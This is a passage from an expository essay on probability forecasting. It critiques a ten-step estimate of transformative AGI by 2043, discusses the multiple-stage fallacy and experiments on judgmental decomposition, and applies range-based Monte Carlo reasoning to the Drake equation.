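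They expect hardware to provide only one or two of the five. The computation that a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year. They count on fifteen more years at that rate, which would multiply it by about 38, because they reserve the last five years before 2043 for mass production. Electricity is an even tighter limit. An AGI at the top of the brain range would use about a gigawatt on 2023 chips, so 100 million of them would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. They also estimate the chance that a replacement for the silicon transistor arrives in time. They give a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is then more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that industry can then produce it on a large scale in time, which multiply to 0.3%.

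Most of the saving would therefore have to come from AGI that needs far less computation than a brain. The paper treats this as an open question and spreads its probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude. Eight of these cover requirements from a ten-thousandth of a brain to ten thousand brains, and the other two cover anything lower or higher. The table combines this range with the paper's hardware estimates.

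| Computation an AGI needs (FLOP per second) | Chance of this need | Hardware improvement required | Chance of that improvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | more than 10,000 times | close to 0% | close to 0% |

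The products add up to 15.6%, which rounds to 16%. The authors add the products instead of multiplying them because the rows are alternative routes to cheap AGI, and any one is enough.

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the first row, where AGI needs at most a ten-thousandth of the computation that the authors attribute to the brain. They give this case a 10% probability without direct evidence. The step's probability also depends on the brain estimate. It rises to about 26% if the whole range of computing requirements moves down by one order of magnitude, and to about 36% if it moves down by two. Sanders gave similar figures in an online discussion of the paper and said that he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat. Even at 36%, the product of all the steps' probabilities is only 0.9%.

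### How far the product can move

A forecaster who disagrees with one step can raise its probability to 100% at most. Doing this for the cost step has the largest effect of any single step, raising the final probability from 0.4% to 2.5%. Doing it for the learning step gives 1.0%, and for chips and electricity 0.9%. Even ruling out all five derailments gives only 1.1%.

Small changes to every step have a much larger effect. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, so ten steps at 58% each would give the same product. For the product to reach 10%, the steps would have to average about 79%, since 0.79^10 is roughly 0.1. For it to reach 50%, they would have to average about 93%. Raising the average by 14 percentage points therefore raises the product from 10% to 50%. Two well-informed people could easily differ by that much on questions such as whether robots will be cheap in twenty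 years.

Removing steps has a similar effect, and a forecaster interested in a different event may have good reason to remove some. One commenter argued that an AGI could threaten humanity without being cheap or having a body, and that the contest's organisers really wanted to know about such threats. Without the cost and robot steps, the product is 4%. Removing the expansion of chips and electricity as well raises it to 9%, close to the lowest of the judges' own estimates. Sanders agreed that he and his co-author would have given a higher probability for a less demanding event, such as AI as intelligent as humans or AI that doubles the world's economic output.

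The deadline matters just as much. The paper puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, a hundred times its figure for 2043, which implies an average of about 91% per step. Sanders's quick guess for 2053 was 3%. He expects the probability to rise slowly, then faster, then level off, and suspects that 2043 comes before the steep part. The low figure for 2043 mostly reflects how long the authors expect the steps to take, since they think AGI is possible and likely to be built eventually.

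### Objections to the steps, and the authors' replies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected readers to distrust their method, writing that "any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds". They considered whether they might have overlooked other routes to transformative AGI, or failed to assume at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded. They denied both, arguing that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AGI and that several of their estimates would be much lower without the earlier successes. They invited critics to supply their own probabilities and predicted that few would find it easy to get above 10%.

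Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that he could not tell what some of the probabilities referred to. The 60% for algorithms might be the probability that suitable algorithms will exist if developers can use unlimited computation. He found 60% surprisingly low for that, and thought the failures of worm simulations and self-driving cars were poor evidence for it because those projects used far less computation than a brain. Or it might be the probability that the algorithms will work with a realistic amount of computation. But the cost step already covers how much computation AGI needs, so the model would count much of the same difficulty twice.

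Sanders replied that he meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. This settles the definition, but the step about algorithms still overlaps with the step about computation. Christiano pointed out that algorithms and computation are largely interchangeable, since a developer can often make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. That makes it hard to estimate whether the algorithms will be good enough without first deciding how much computation they may use.

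Self-driving cars illustrate the problem. A commenter noted that they ran on about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If driving uses even 1% of a brain that performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹, the cars had less than a thousandth of the computation they needed, so their failures reveal little about the algorithms. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate. He said early AI systems might need anything from 10¹⁴ to 10²³ FLOP per second to drive, which put the cars at the bottom of the range he would have predicted. They had also taken many years to get that far and still coped badly with unfamiliar roads and unusual situations. His answer is consistent with the model only because the range is so wide that almost no result could have counted against it.

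Christiano also thought that 40% was too low for the learning step. Developers already train AI systems by running many copies at once, and he considered it very likely that 10,000 copies could cut the time required by at least a factor of ten. Sanders agreed that learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023. But an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn nearly every human job, and for some jobs it would need slow feedback from the real world. He was open to a higher figure, though he said that Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic. The right probability for the step therefore depends on when the algorithms arrive, and a single number cannot cover every arrival date. Someone who expects them by 2030 should give the step much more than 40%.

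These exchanges stemmed from a disagreement about how much early AI will speed up the development of better AI. Christiano expects AI to automate research well before it can do every physical job, and to help overcome the remaining obstacles. Sanders expects bottlenecks in the work that AI still does badly, and in the supply of chips for experiments. Sanders suggested that this was their main disagreement, and Christiano agreed.

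Other readers questioned the derailments. One argued that their probabilities didn't fully account for the earlier steps having succeeded. If chip production has expanded massively, Taiwan is probably less important, so a war there should do less damage. Strict regulation would also slow down algorithms and hardware, so a world that has succeeded at both has probably avoided it. Timing was another problem. The paper gives the first five steps only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, which suggests that if they do happen, it will be just before the deadline. That leaves little time for a derailment, yet the model gives one a 62% chance.

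Sanders accepted that their estimate for Taiwan might be too pessimistic. He also explained that the first five steps give the chance of transformative AGI if there are no derailments, and the other five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that would otherwise have reached it. The derailments do not have to come after the first five steps, so a war in 2030 can count as one even if the robots would not have been ready until 2042.

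The same commenter then proposed making the model symmetrical. If extreme events can stop a world that was on course for transformative AGI, others should be able to rescue a world that was not. The examples were an international race to build AGI, an expensive but superhuman AGI that makes crucial scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, there is about a 14% chance that at least one does. The calculation then becomes

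$$0.99 \times 0.14 + 0.01 \times 0.38 \approx 0.14$$

where 0.38 is the chance of avoiding all five derailments. The result is about 14%, over thirty times the original estimate.

The 5% figures were only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that nothing derails a world after its rescue. Applying the same 38% chance of avoiding derailment to those worlds lowers the result to about 6%. The commenter acknowledged that a world on course to miss the deadline by decades is much harder to rescue than a barely successful one is to derail. But even if each rescue has only a 1% chance, the original calculation still gives about 3%. Sanders conceded that the paper had not explicitly assigned any probability to such rescues, and said that doing so was very reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers.

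## Errors in multiplying steps, and whether decomposition improves judgment

Most objections to the ten-step model concerned particular estimates, but other critics distrust the method itself. They argue that a forecaster who lists enough necessary steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities will get a low probability whether or not the event is unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

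### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. The stages were an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

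By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Arbital's reference article on Yudkowsky's argument. Trump won the nomination.

Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015, since the nomination surprised many people. The likelier mistake was the 25% chance of passing the last two stages. If Trump had survived the scrutiny and won the early votes, his support had to be stronger than Silver believed in August, and that support would also help him through the last two stages. Silver had probably pictured the weak candidate of August when he estimated those stages. The market price required about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention.

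Correcting the combined probability of the last two stages from 25% to 75% raises the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%. A larger correction requires higher probabilities for the second, third and fourth stages too, each of which should also have been estimated assuming the earlier stages had succeeded.

Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender by January 2016, and that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. On that account, Silver's site went wrong mainly by keeping the six-stage theory as evidence against it accumulated.

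### Dependence between steps

To illustrate the effect of dependence, suppose an event requires ten steps and a forecaster gives each one a 58% chance. Multiplying gives 0.58^10, or 0.4%, the same result as the ten-step AGI model.

Now suppose that the steps share a common cause. The world is equally likely to be "easy", in which case each step has a 90% chance, or "hard", in which case each has a 26% chance. The average for any single step is still 58%. But the chance of all ten is

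$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90)^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.26)^{10} \approx 0.17$$

Nearly all of the 17% comes from the easy world, where ten successes in a row have a 35% chance. In the hard world, the chance is about one in 700,000. The forecaster who multiplied ten probabilities of 58% got an answer 40 times too low, even though 58% was the correct probability for each step considered alone.

Under the chain rule, each success should raise the estimate for the next step, because it is evidence that the world is easy. After $k$ successes, the correct chance for the next step is

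$$\frac{0.90^{\,k+1} + 0.26^{\,k+1}}{0.90^{\,k} + 0.26^{\,k}}$$

| Steps that have succeeded | Chance that the world is easy | Correct chance for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 92% | 85% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 90% |

Multiplying the ten correct figures gives 17% again. Most of the change comes within the first three successes, so a forecaster who gives similar numbers for the second and eighth steps has probably not accounted for the earlier successes.

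The rule is hard to apply even for someone who knows it because, as Arbital points out, people revise their views much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. In the example, a forecaster who moves only halfway from 58% to the correct figure at every step gets 3.3%, which is eight times the careless answer but a fifth of the correct one.

In the ten-step model, the cost step and the step on chips and electricity share a cause, which is how much computation AGI requires. Success at the early steps can also lower the chance of the later ones, for example if approaching AGI makes a war or strict regulation more likely. Multiplying unconditional probabilities then gives too high an answer.

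### Bypassed steps and reluctance to say 98%

A step may turn out to be unnecessary. Trump accumulated so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight, so he never had to win the sixth. When an event can still happen after a step fails, the forecaster has to replace the step's probability $p$ with $p + (1-p)b$, where $b$ is the chance of getting past a failed step another way. With six steps at 50% each and a 40% chance of another way through after each failure, each factor rises from 50% to 70%, and the product from 1.6% to 12%.

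People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, which does little harm to a single estimate but compounds when many are multiplied. Someone who says 90% when the right figure is 98% is off by eight percentage points on one step. Over ten such steps, they get 35% when the right answer is 82%. A forecaster unwilling to go above 80% on any step cannot get more than 11%.

Arbital adds that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially prone to this error. They know that people who say they are 90% confident are often right less than 90% of the time, so a 90% chance at the convention would have looked reckless to them without a market price to support it.

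The same habit makes the answer depend on how finely the forecaster divides the event. Three steps at 80% each give 51%. Splitting each step into two equally likely halves should leave the result unchanged, which requires about 89% for each half. But a forecaster who still finds 80% reasonable for each of the six steps gets 26%. A sceptic can therefore lower a forecast by listing more steps, without giving any step a probability that looks unfairly low.

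### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky concluded that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it. The usual reply is that the chain rule is a theorem, so the product is right if every step is necessary and every conditional probability is right, however many steps there are. In the example above, the error was in the ten entries of 58%, not in the multiplication. A critic of a particular step model therefore has to find a step whose probability is too low or a route that the model leaves out. The number of steps is a reason to look for such errors, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

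Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had used conditional probabilities, as a footnote explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had considered other routes to revival and thought them negligible, giving less than 0.1% to reviving the body physically instead of scanning the brain and simulating it. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for reasons to say no, and he had set the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

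Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine that several earlier steps have succeeded and to fully absorb what that would mean, and he thought this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that the first version of his model had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

Kaufman still recommends breaking a forecast into steps, because it makes the forecaster think through what has to happen. His evidence is the conversion funnel, a common tool in marketing. A company estimates what share of people will see an advertisement, what share of those will visit its website and what share of visitors will buy, then multiplies the three. Kaufman reports that this does much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gives no figures. But a company can measure each rate on thousands of earlier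 customers, and forecasters of transformative AI have no comparable data.

Two famous examples cannot establish that step models usually give probabilities that are too low. Critics remember Silver's forecast because Trump won. Most of that year's Republican candidates lost, and a six-stage model that gave each of them a small chance would have looked sensible. Measuring a bias would require collecting many step forecasts without knowing the outcomes, then comparing the forecast probabilities with how often the events happened.

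Few studies seem to have tested whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that found surprisingly little research on the question. The successes the review describes concerned forecasts that extend a series of past numbers, which is a different task from multiplying probabilities. People did better in one case when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately, and in another when they estimated the effect of each special event separately. The post's author first presented the lack of research as a weakness of the method, then changed the title when a commenter pointed out that the evidence against decomposition was just as weak.

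The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some with explicit steps and some without. The experiment could detect a large bias on ordinary questions. It would be a weak test of 2% forecasts, because 70 of them should produce one or two events if they are accurate and only three or four if the true chance is 5%.

### The reverse error

A forecaster can inflate a probability by listing alternative routes to an event, any one of which is enough. Suppose an event has ten routes, each with a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Adding the ten chances would give 100%, which is correct only if no two routes can occur together.

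Dependence matters here as well. If each route has a 50% chance of working in one world out of five and no chance in the other four, the average for each route is still 10%, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%. Treating these routes as independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one success, whereas treating the steps as independent understated the chance that all ten would succeed.

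Reluctance to use extreme probabilities also pushes the answer up. Twenty far-fetched routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, if they are independent. If the right figure for each is 0.5%, the chance is 9.5%. The argument about rescues at the end of the discussion of the ten-step model is open to this error. Three rescues at 5% each gave 14%, and adding six more at 5% would give 37%.

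People seldom write this calculation down. More often they say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to conclude that it is likely. The reverse error is therefore harder to catch than the original one, because a step model shows the numbers that a critic can dispute.

### How a list changes the judgment

A model that divides success into necessary steps is also a list of ways to fail, because the event won't happen if any step fails. Psychologists have studied how such lists affect people's estimates.

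In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used the kind of diagram that engineers draw to organise what could go wrong with a system. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had seven main branches, including ignition system faults, fuel system faults, vandalism and "all other problems". The researchers asked car mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and divide them among the branches. A second group of mechanics saw the diagram with three branches removed.

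The removed causes were just as common as before, so the second group should have counted all of those cases under "all other problems". For instance, if people with the full diagram put 40 cases in the three removed branches and 6 under "all other problems", people with the short diagram should have put 46 there. The mechanics added far too few, as did students in the same series of experiments, so their estimates left out most of the removed cases.

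In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject adjusted more fully for missing branches, but still not completely.

Naming possibilities has the opposite effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge an event's description instead of the event itself. Spelling out what an event includes, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more probable than death from "natural causes", although both cover the same deaths. Spelling out the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability.

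One explanation is that people take the longer description as a hint that the researchers consider those causes important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking participants to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. The digit was arbitrary, so participants couldn't take it as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, which is impossible for the true percentages.

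A forecaster who considers war, regulation, pandemics and depressions separately may therefore arrive at a higher total chance of derailment than one who considers derailment as a whole. These experiments do not determine which forecaster is closer to the truth, because the first may exaggerate the dangers or the second may overlook some. They do imply that the choice of what to list can change the estimate before anyone looks at evidence.

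### Experiments on estimating quantities

Decomposition has a better record with unfamiliar quantities, at least when they are very large. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students up to five questions about American life. Half answered directly. For the others, the researchers split each question into parts, had the students estimate each part, and then combined the estimates. For the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in 1970, for example, these students estimated the population, family size, the share of families with cameras and so on.

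The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 is an error of one order of magnitude. Decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate than direct ones in nine of 13 comparisons and less accurate in one. For American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Decomposition barely helped with the number of families in the United States, which students could already estimate to within about 30% or 40%.

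The hardest question concerned a radio contest in which Philadelphia schoolchildren sent in 66.5 million handwritten postcards. The median direct estimates were wrong by factors of 831 and 351 in the two groups that answered this question. Decomposition reduced the errors, but only to factors of 148 and 185.

Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, showed that decomposition can also make estimates worse. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to answer directly or in parts. The researchers expected decomposition to help only when the answer was both uncertain and extreme, where extreme meant at least seven digits long. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios.

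| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
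| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production in a year, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as roughly twenty-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. For three of the six large quantities, the error shrank by less than a factor of two or grew.

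The question about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can fail. One of its parts was the population of the United States, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two. The parts were as hard to estimate as the answer itself, and multiplying them compounded the errors. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition works only when people can estimate the parts better than the whole and their errors are not all in the same direction.

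The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that errors in the same direction are a particular danger when a forecaster multiplies estimates. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If a pessimist sets each of ten probabilities 20% below its proper value, their product is about a ninth of what it should be. One person usually supplies every number in a step model, so that person's optimism or pessimism is likely to affect them all.

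Decomposition did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to be within a tenth of the true value, but 11% were. Those who answered in parts expected 33% to be that close, but 9% were.

In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) examined confidence more closely by asking for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Participants gave five points for each quantity, such as the value they were 99% sure it would not exceed. Some judged the quantity directly, some judged parts the experimenters had chosen, and some chose their own parts. Neither form of decomposition significantly improved the medians or the calibration.

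Decomposition did reverse the direction of the errors. People who judged directly tended to guess too low, and true values were often above the limit they were 99% sure would not be exceeded. People who decomposed tended to guess too high, and true values were often below the limit they were 99% sure would be exceeded. A forecaster's direct and decomposed estimates may therefore be biased in opposite directions, so agreement between them would be better evidence than either alone.

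These results are more relevant to threshold models than to step models, because the computation that AGI requires is a huge, unfamiliar quantity, and decomposition has helped people estimate such quantities. But the participants in these experiments were estimating quantities that could be looked up, and they were familiar with at least some of the parts, whereas the parts of an AGI estimate may be as obscure as the whole.

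### Experiments on probabilities

The human experiment closest to a step model is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Sometimes they judged the probability of a statement directly. Sometimes they first considered a related event, then judged the statement's probability given that event and given its absence. The researchers combined the judgments with the formula

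$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when students answered the questionnaire again. The researchers attribute the gain to random errors partly cancelling out and to fewer overly extreme answers.

This supports the use of conditional probabilities, but unlike a step model, the formula includes the case in which $B$ does not happen. Suppose that $B$ has a 60% chance, and that $A$ has a 70% chance if $B$ happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The formula gives $A$ a probability of 42% + 8%, or 50%. A step model that treats $B$ as necessary would give only 42%. A step model also lacks the averaging that made students' answers less extreme, so multiplying ten moderate answers produces an extreme result.

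More recent tests use language models, which can answer hundreds of forecasting questions quickly. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 differently worded instructions. The questions covered topics such as elections, prices and the weather, and the answers became known in December 2024. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

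Asking the models to decompose the event worsened the score by 0.007 compared with simply asking for a probability, and asking for a Fermi estimate worsened it by 0.008. Neither difference was statistically significant. Asking them to use Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and revising it with evidence) worsened the score by 0.030, a statistically significant difference.

In a second experiment with six models, the researchers tested an instruction written by experienced human forecasters. It asked the model to name two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds. The instruction worsened the score by 0.023, which was also significant. The procedure resembles the one that helped the business students, except that it never asks for the odds if the related statement is false, and the model chooses the final odds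 by judgment instead of calculating them. The experiment tested only a few sentences of instruction, on models that were not much better than a coin toss at these questions, so it does not show whether careful multiplication helps.

In *ForecastCompass*, Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) report better results from a different use of factors. Their system reviews its forecasts once the outcomes are known and records which signals were useful for each type of question. For a question about an app's future ranking, it might learn to look at recent movement in the rankings instead of the app's fame. The researchers tested it with two language models on two sets of forecasting questions. In all four combinations, its average accuracy and calibration were better than those of the same model without a memory and of models with general-purpose memory systems.

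This system treats factors as things to look for and does not multiply probabilities of steps. It also learns which factors matter from questions that are resolved each week. Forecasters of transformative AI have no resolved cases, so they cannot check their choice of factors this way.

### Checks to run on a step model

A reader can test the later steps by dividing the final probability by the running product at any point. The result is the probability the model implies if every step up to that point succeeds. In the ten-step AGI model, success on both suitable algorithms and fast learning would raise the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 to only 1.7%. Someone who would expect a much higher probability after those two successes would need to raise the later figures. Silver could have run this check in August 2015 by asking what chance he would give Trump after four victories.

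Another way to check for dependence is to estimate two neighbouring steps as one. If the separate estimates are 60% and 70%, the combined estimate should be 42%. A forecaster whose combined estimate is 55% has probably failed to condition the second step on the first, or has set both probabilities too low.

Forecasters can test each step by supposing that it failed but the event happened anyway, and then trying to explain how. If they can think of a plausible explanation, the step is not strictly necessary, and its factor should include the chance of bypassing it. For a model with many alternative routes, they can suppose that the most promising route failed and ask whether the others would still look as good.

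To check whether decomposition helps, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest having some people estimate the whole directly and others estimate the parts. If the answers built from the parts vary more than the direct ones, decomposition has added error, and the direct estimates are the better guide.

The last check is to build the opposite model. After multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for transformative AI to arrive by a certain date, a forecaster can list what would have to happen for it not to arrive by then, such as every major laboratory failing to find the missing algorithms, and multiply those probabilities too. The two answers should add up to 100%. If the first model gives 2% and the second gives 30%, the 68-point shortfall measures how much the answer depends on which outcome the forecaster divided into steps.

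## Putting ranges in place of single numbers

A forecaster who enters a single number for an uncertain factor treats that factor as known exactly. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this habit created the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. They replace each single number in the Drake equation with a range of possible values and multiply the ranges. Forecasters can apply the same method to AI, but it changes the answers to only some questions.

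### A galaxy with nine unknown factors

Sandberg and colleagues introduce the method with a toy model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally plausible.

Someone who uses point estimates would enter the average, 0.1, nine times. The chance per star is then one in a billion, and the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is

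$$(1 - 10^{-9})^{10^{11}} \approx e^{-100} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

An empty galaxy would therefore be astonishing.

Monte Carlo sampling gives a very different answer. A computer picks a random value between 0 and 0.2 for each of the nine factors. If it picks 0.15, 0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.02, 0.08, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.06, the product is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a galaxy with these values would have 27 civilisations on average and almost no chance of being empty. A second run might pick 0.03, 0.12, 0.01, 0.16, 0.09, 0.05, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.14. The product is then 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives 1.3 civilisations on average and a 27% chance of none. The probability of an empty galaxy is the average of these chances over thousands of runs, which is 21.45%.

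The average number of civilisations over all the runs is still 100, but a few runs with thousands of civilisations raise that average. The median run has only about nine, and many runs have fewer than one.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates this with a coin toss. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it came up heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but finding none should surprise nobody, since there is a 50% chance of it.

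Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate the toy model's answer to within about half a percentage point. More runs would reduce this sampling error, but not any error that comes from choosing the wrong ranges.

### Two estimates for the real galaxy

Sandberg and colleagues chose the ranges for the real Drake equation in two ways. The first was to collect the values that other scientists had published for each of the seven factors, pick one value per factor at random, and multiply the seven picks together. A single run might combine an optimist's figure for the origin of life with a pessimist's figure for how long civilisations last.

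This exercise produced the median of 100 civilisations and the mean of 53 million. Of the scientists' own totals, 64% were above 100, and a galaxy with an expected 100 civilisations is almost certainly not empty. Yet 30% of the recombined totals were below one, and 10% were so low that humans would probably be alone in the observable universe. The lower tail of the recombined totals is more than 30 orders of magnitude long, whereas the scientists' own totals span only eleven. Few individual scientists had combined pessimistic estimates for several factors, as the recombination sometimes does.

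The second exercise was based directly on the state of the science. Sandberg and colleagues define a factor's log-uncertainty as the number of orders of magnitude that current knowledge leaves open. A log-uncertainty of 3 means that it would be bold to claim a range narrower than a thousandfold. The table gives their figures and the ranges they entered in the simulation. For every factor except the origin of life, they treated each order of magnitude within the range as equally likely.

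| Factor | Log-uncertainty | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 0.9 | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | below 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life arises | at least 200 | see below |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 3 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that others can detect | 2 | 0.01 to 1 |
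| Years for which a civilisation is detectable | 8.3 | 100 to 10 billion |

The figure of 200 for the origin of life comes mainly from uncertainty about how often life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals. The chance that life arises on a planet depends on that rate, the volume of chemicals, and the time available. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and the volume by at least twenty, since life might need an ocean or only a thin film near a hot spring. The rate is far more uncertain because nobody knows how large a molecule had to form by chance before evolution could begin. If each extra component made success ten times less likely, not knowing whether the molecule needed 50 components or 250 would leave the rate uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude.

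They therefore gave the number of times life starts on a habitable planet a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That median is high, which works against their own conclusion. In about half the runs, life then appears on nearly every habitable planet, and in many of the others it appears almost nowhere.

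The resulting mean is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The chance that the expected number is below one is 52%, which is close to the chance that humans are alone in the Milky Way. The chance that they are alone in the observable universe is 38%.

These figures describe what scientists should have believed before looking for aliens. Failing to find any raises them, and how much depends on what counts as a failure. A search of 1,000 stars without a signal raises the 52% only to 53%. If any nearby civilisation would have settled the whole galaxy by now, the absence of settlers raises it to 99.6%. The figures for the observable universe in these two cases are 39% and 85%.

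### Why the widest factor dominates

The simulation's result depends almost entirely on the factor for the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed the other six factors at the most optimistic values in the literature, they still got a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy.

The arithmetic of log-normal factors explains why. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, so are their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). For three independent factors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the product is

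$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2}$$

The widths of their 90% ranges combine in the same way. If the three ranges are one, two and three orders of magnitude wide, the range for the product is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 9}$, or about 3.7 orders of magnitude. This is less than the sum of the widths, which is six, because independent factors are seldom all near their lowest values or all near their highest at once.

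The factor with the widest range accounts for 9/14, or 64%, of the variance. The next table shows what a forecaster would gain by learning more about each factor.

| Research result | Width of the product's 90% range, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 3.7 |
| The one-order factor becomes known exactly | 3.6 |
| The two-order factor becomes known exactly | 3.2 |
| The three-order factor's range halves | 2.7 |
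| The three-order factor becomes known exactly | 2.2 |

Halving the widest range improves the forecast more than eliminating the uncertainty in either of the other two factors. Spending months refining a factor already known to within an order of magnitude therefore barely improves the forecast.

In the Drake simulation, the origin of life contributes 2,500 units of variance before the fraction of planets with life is capped at one, while the other six factors together contribute about seven.

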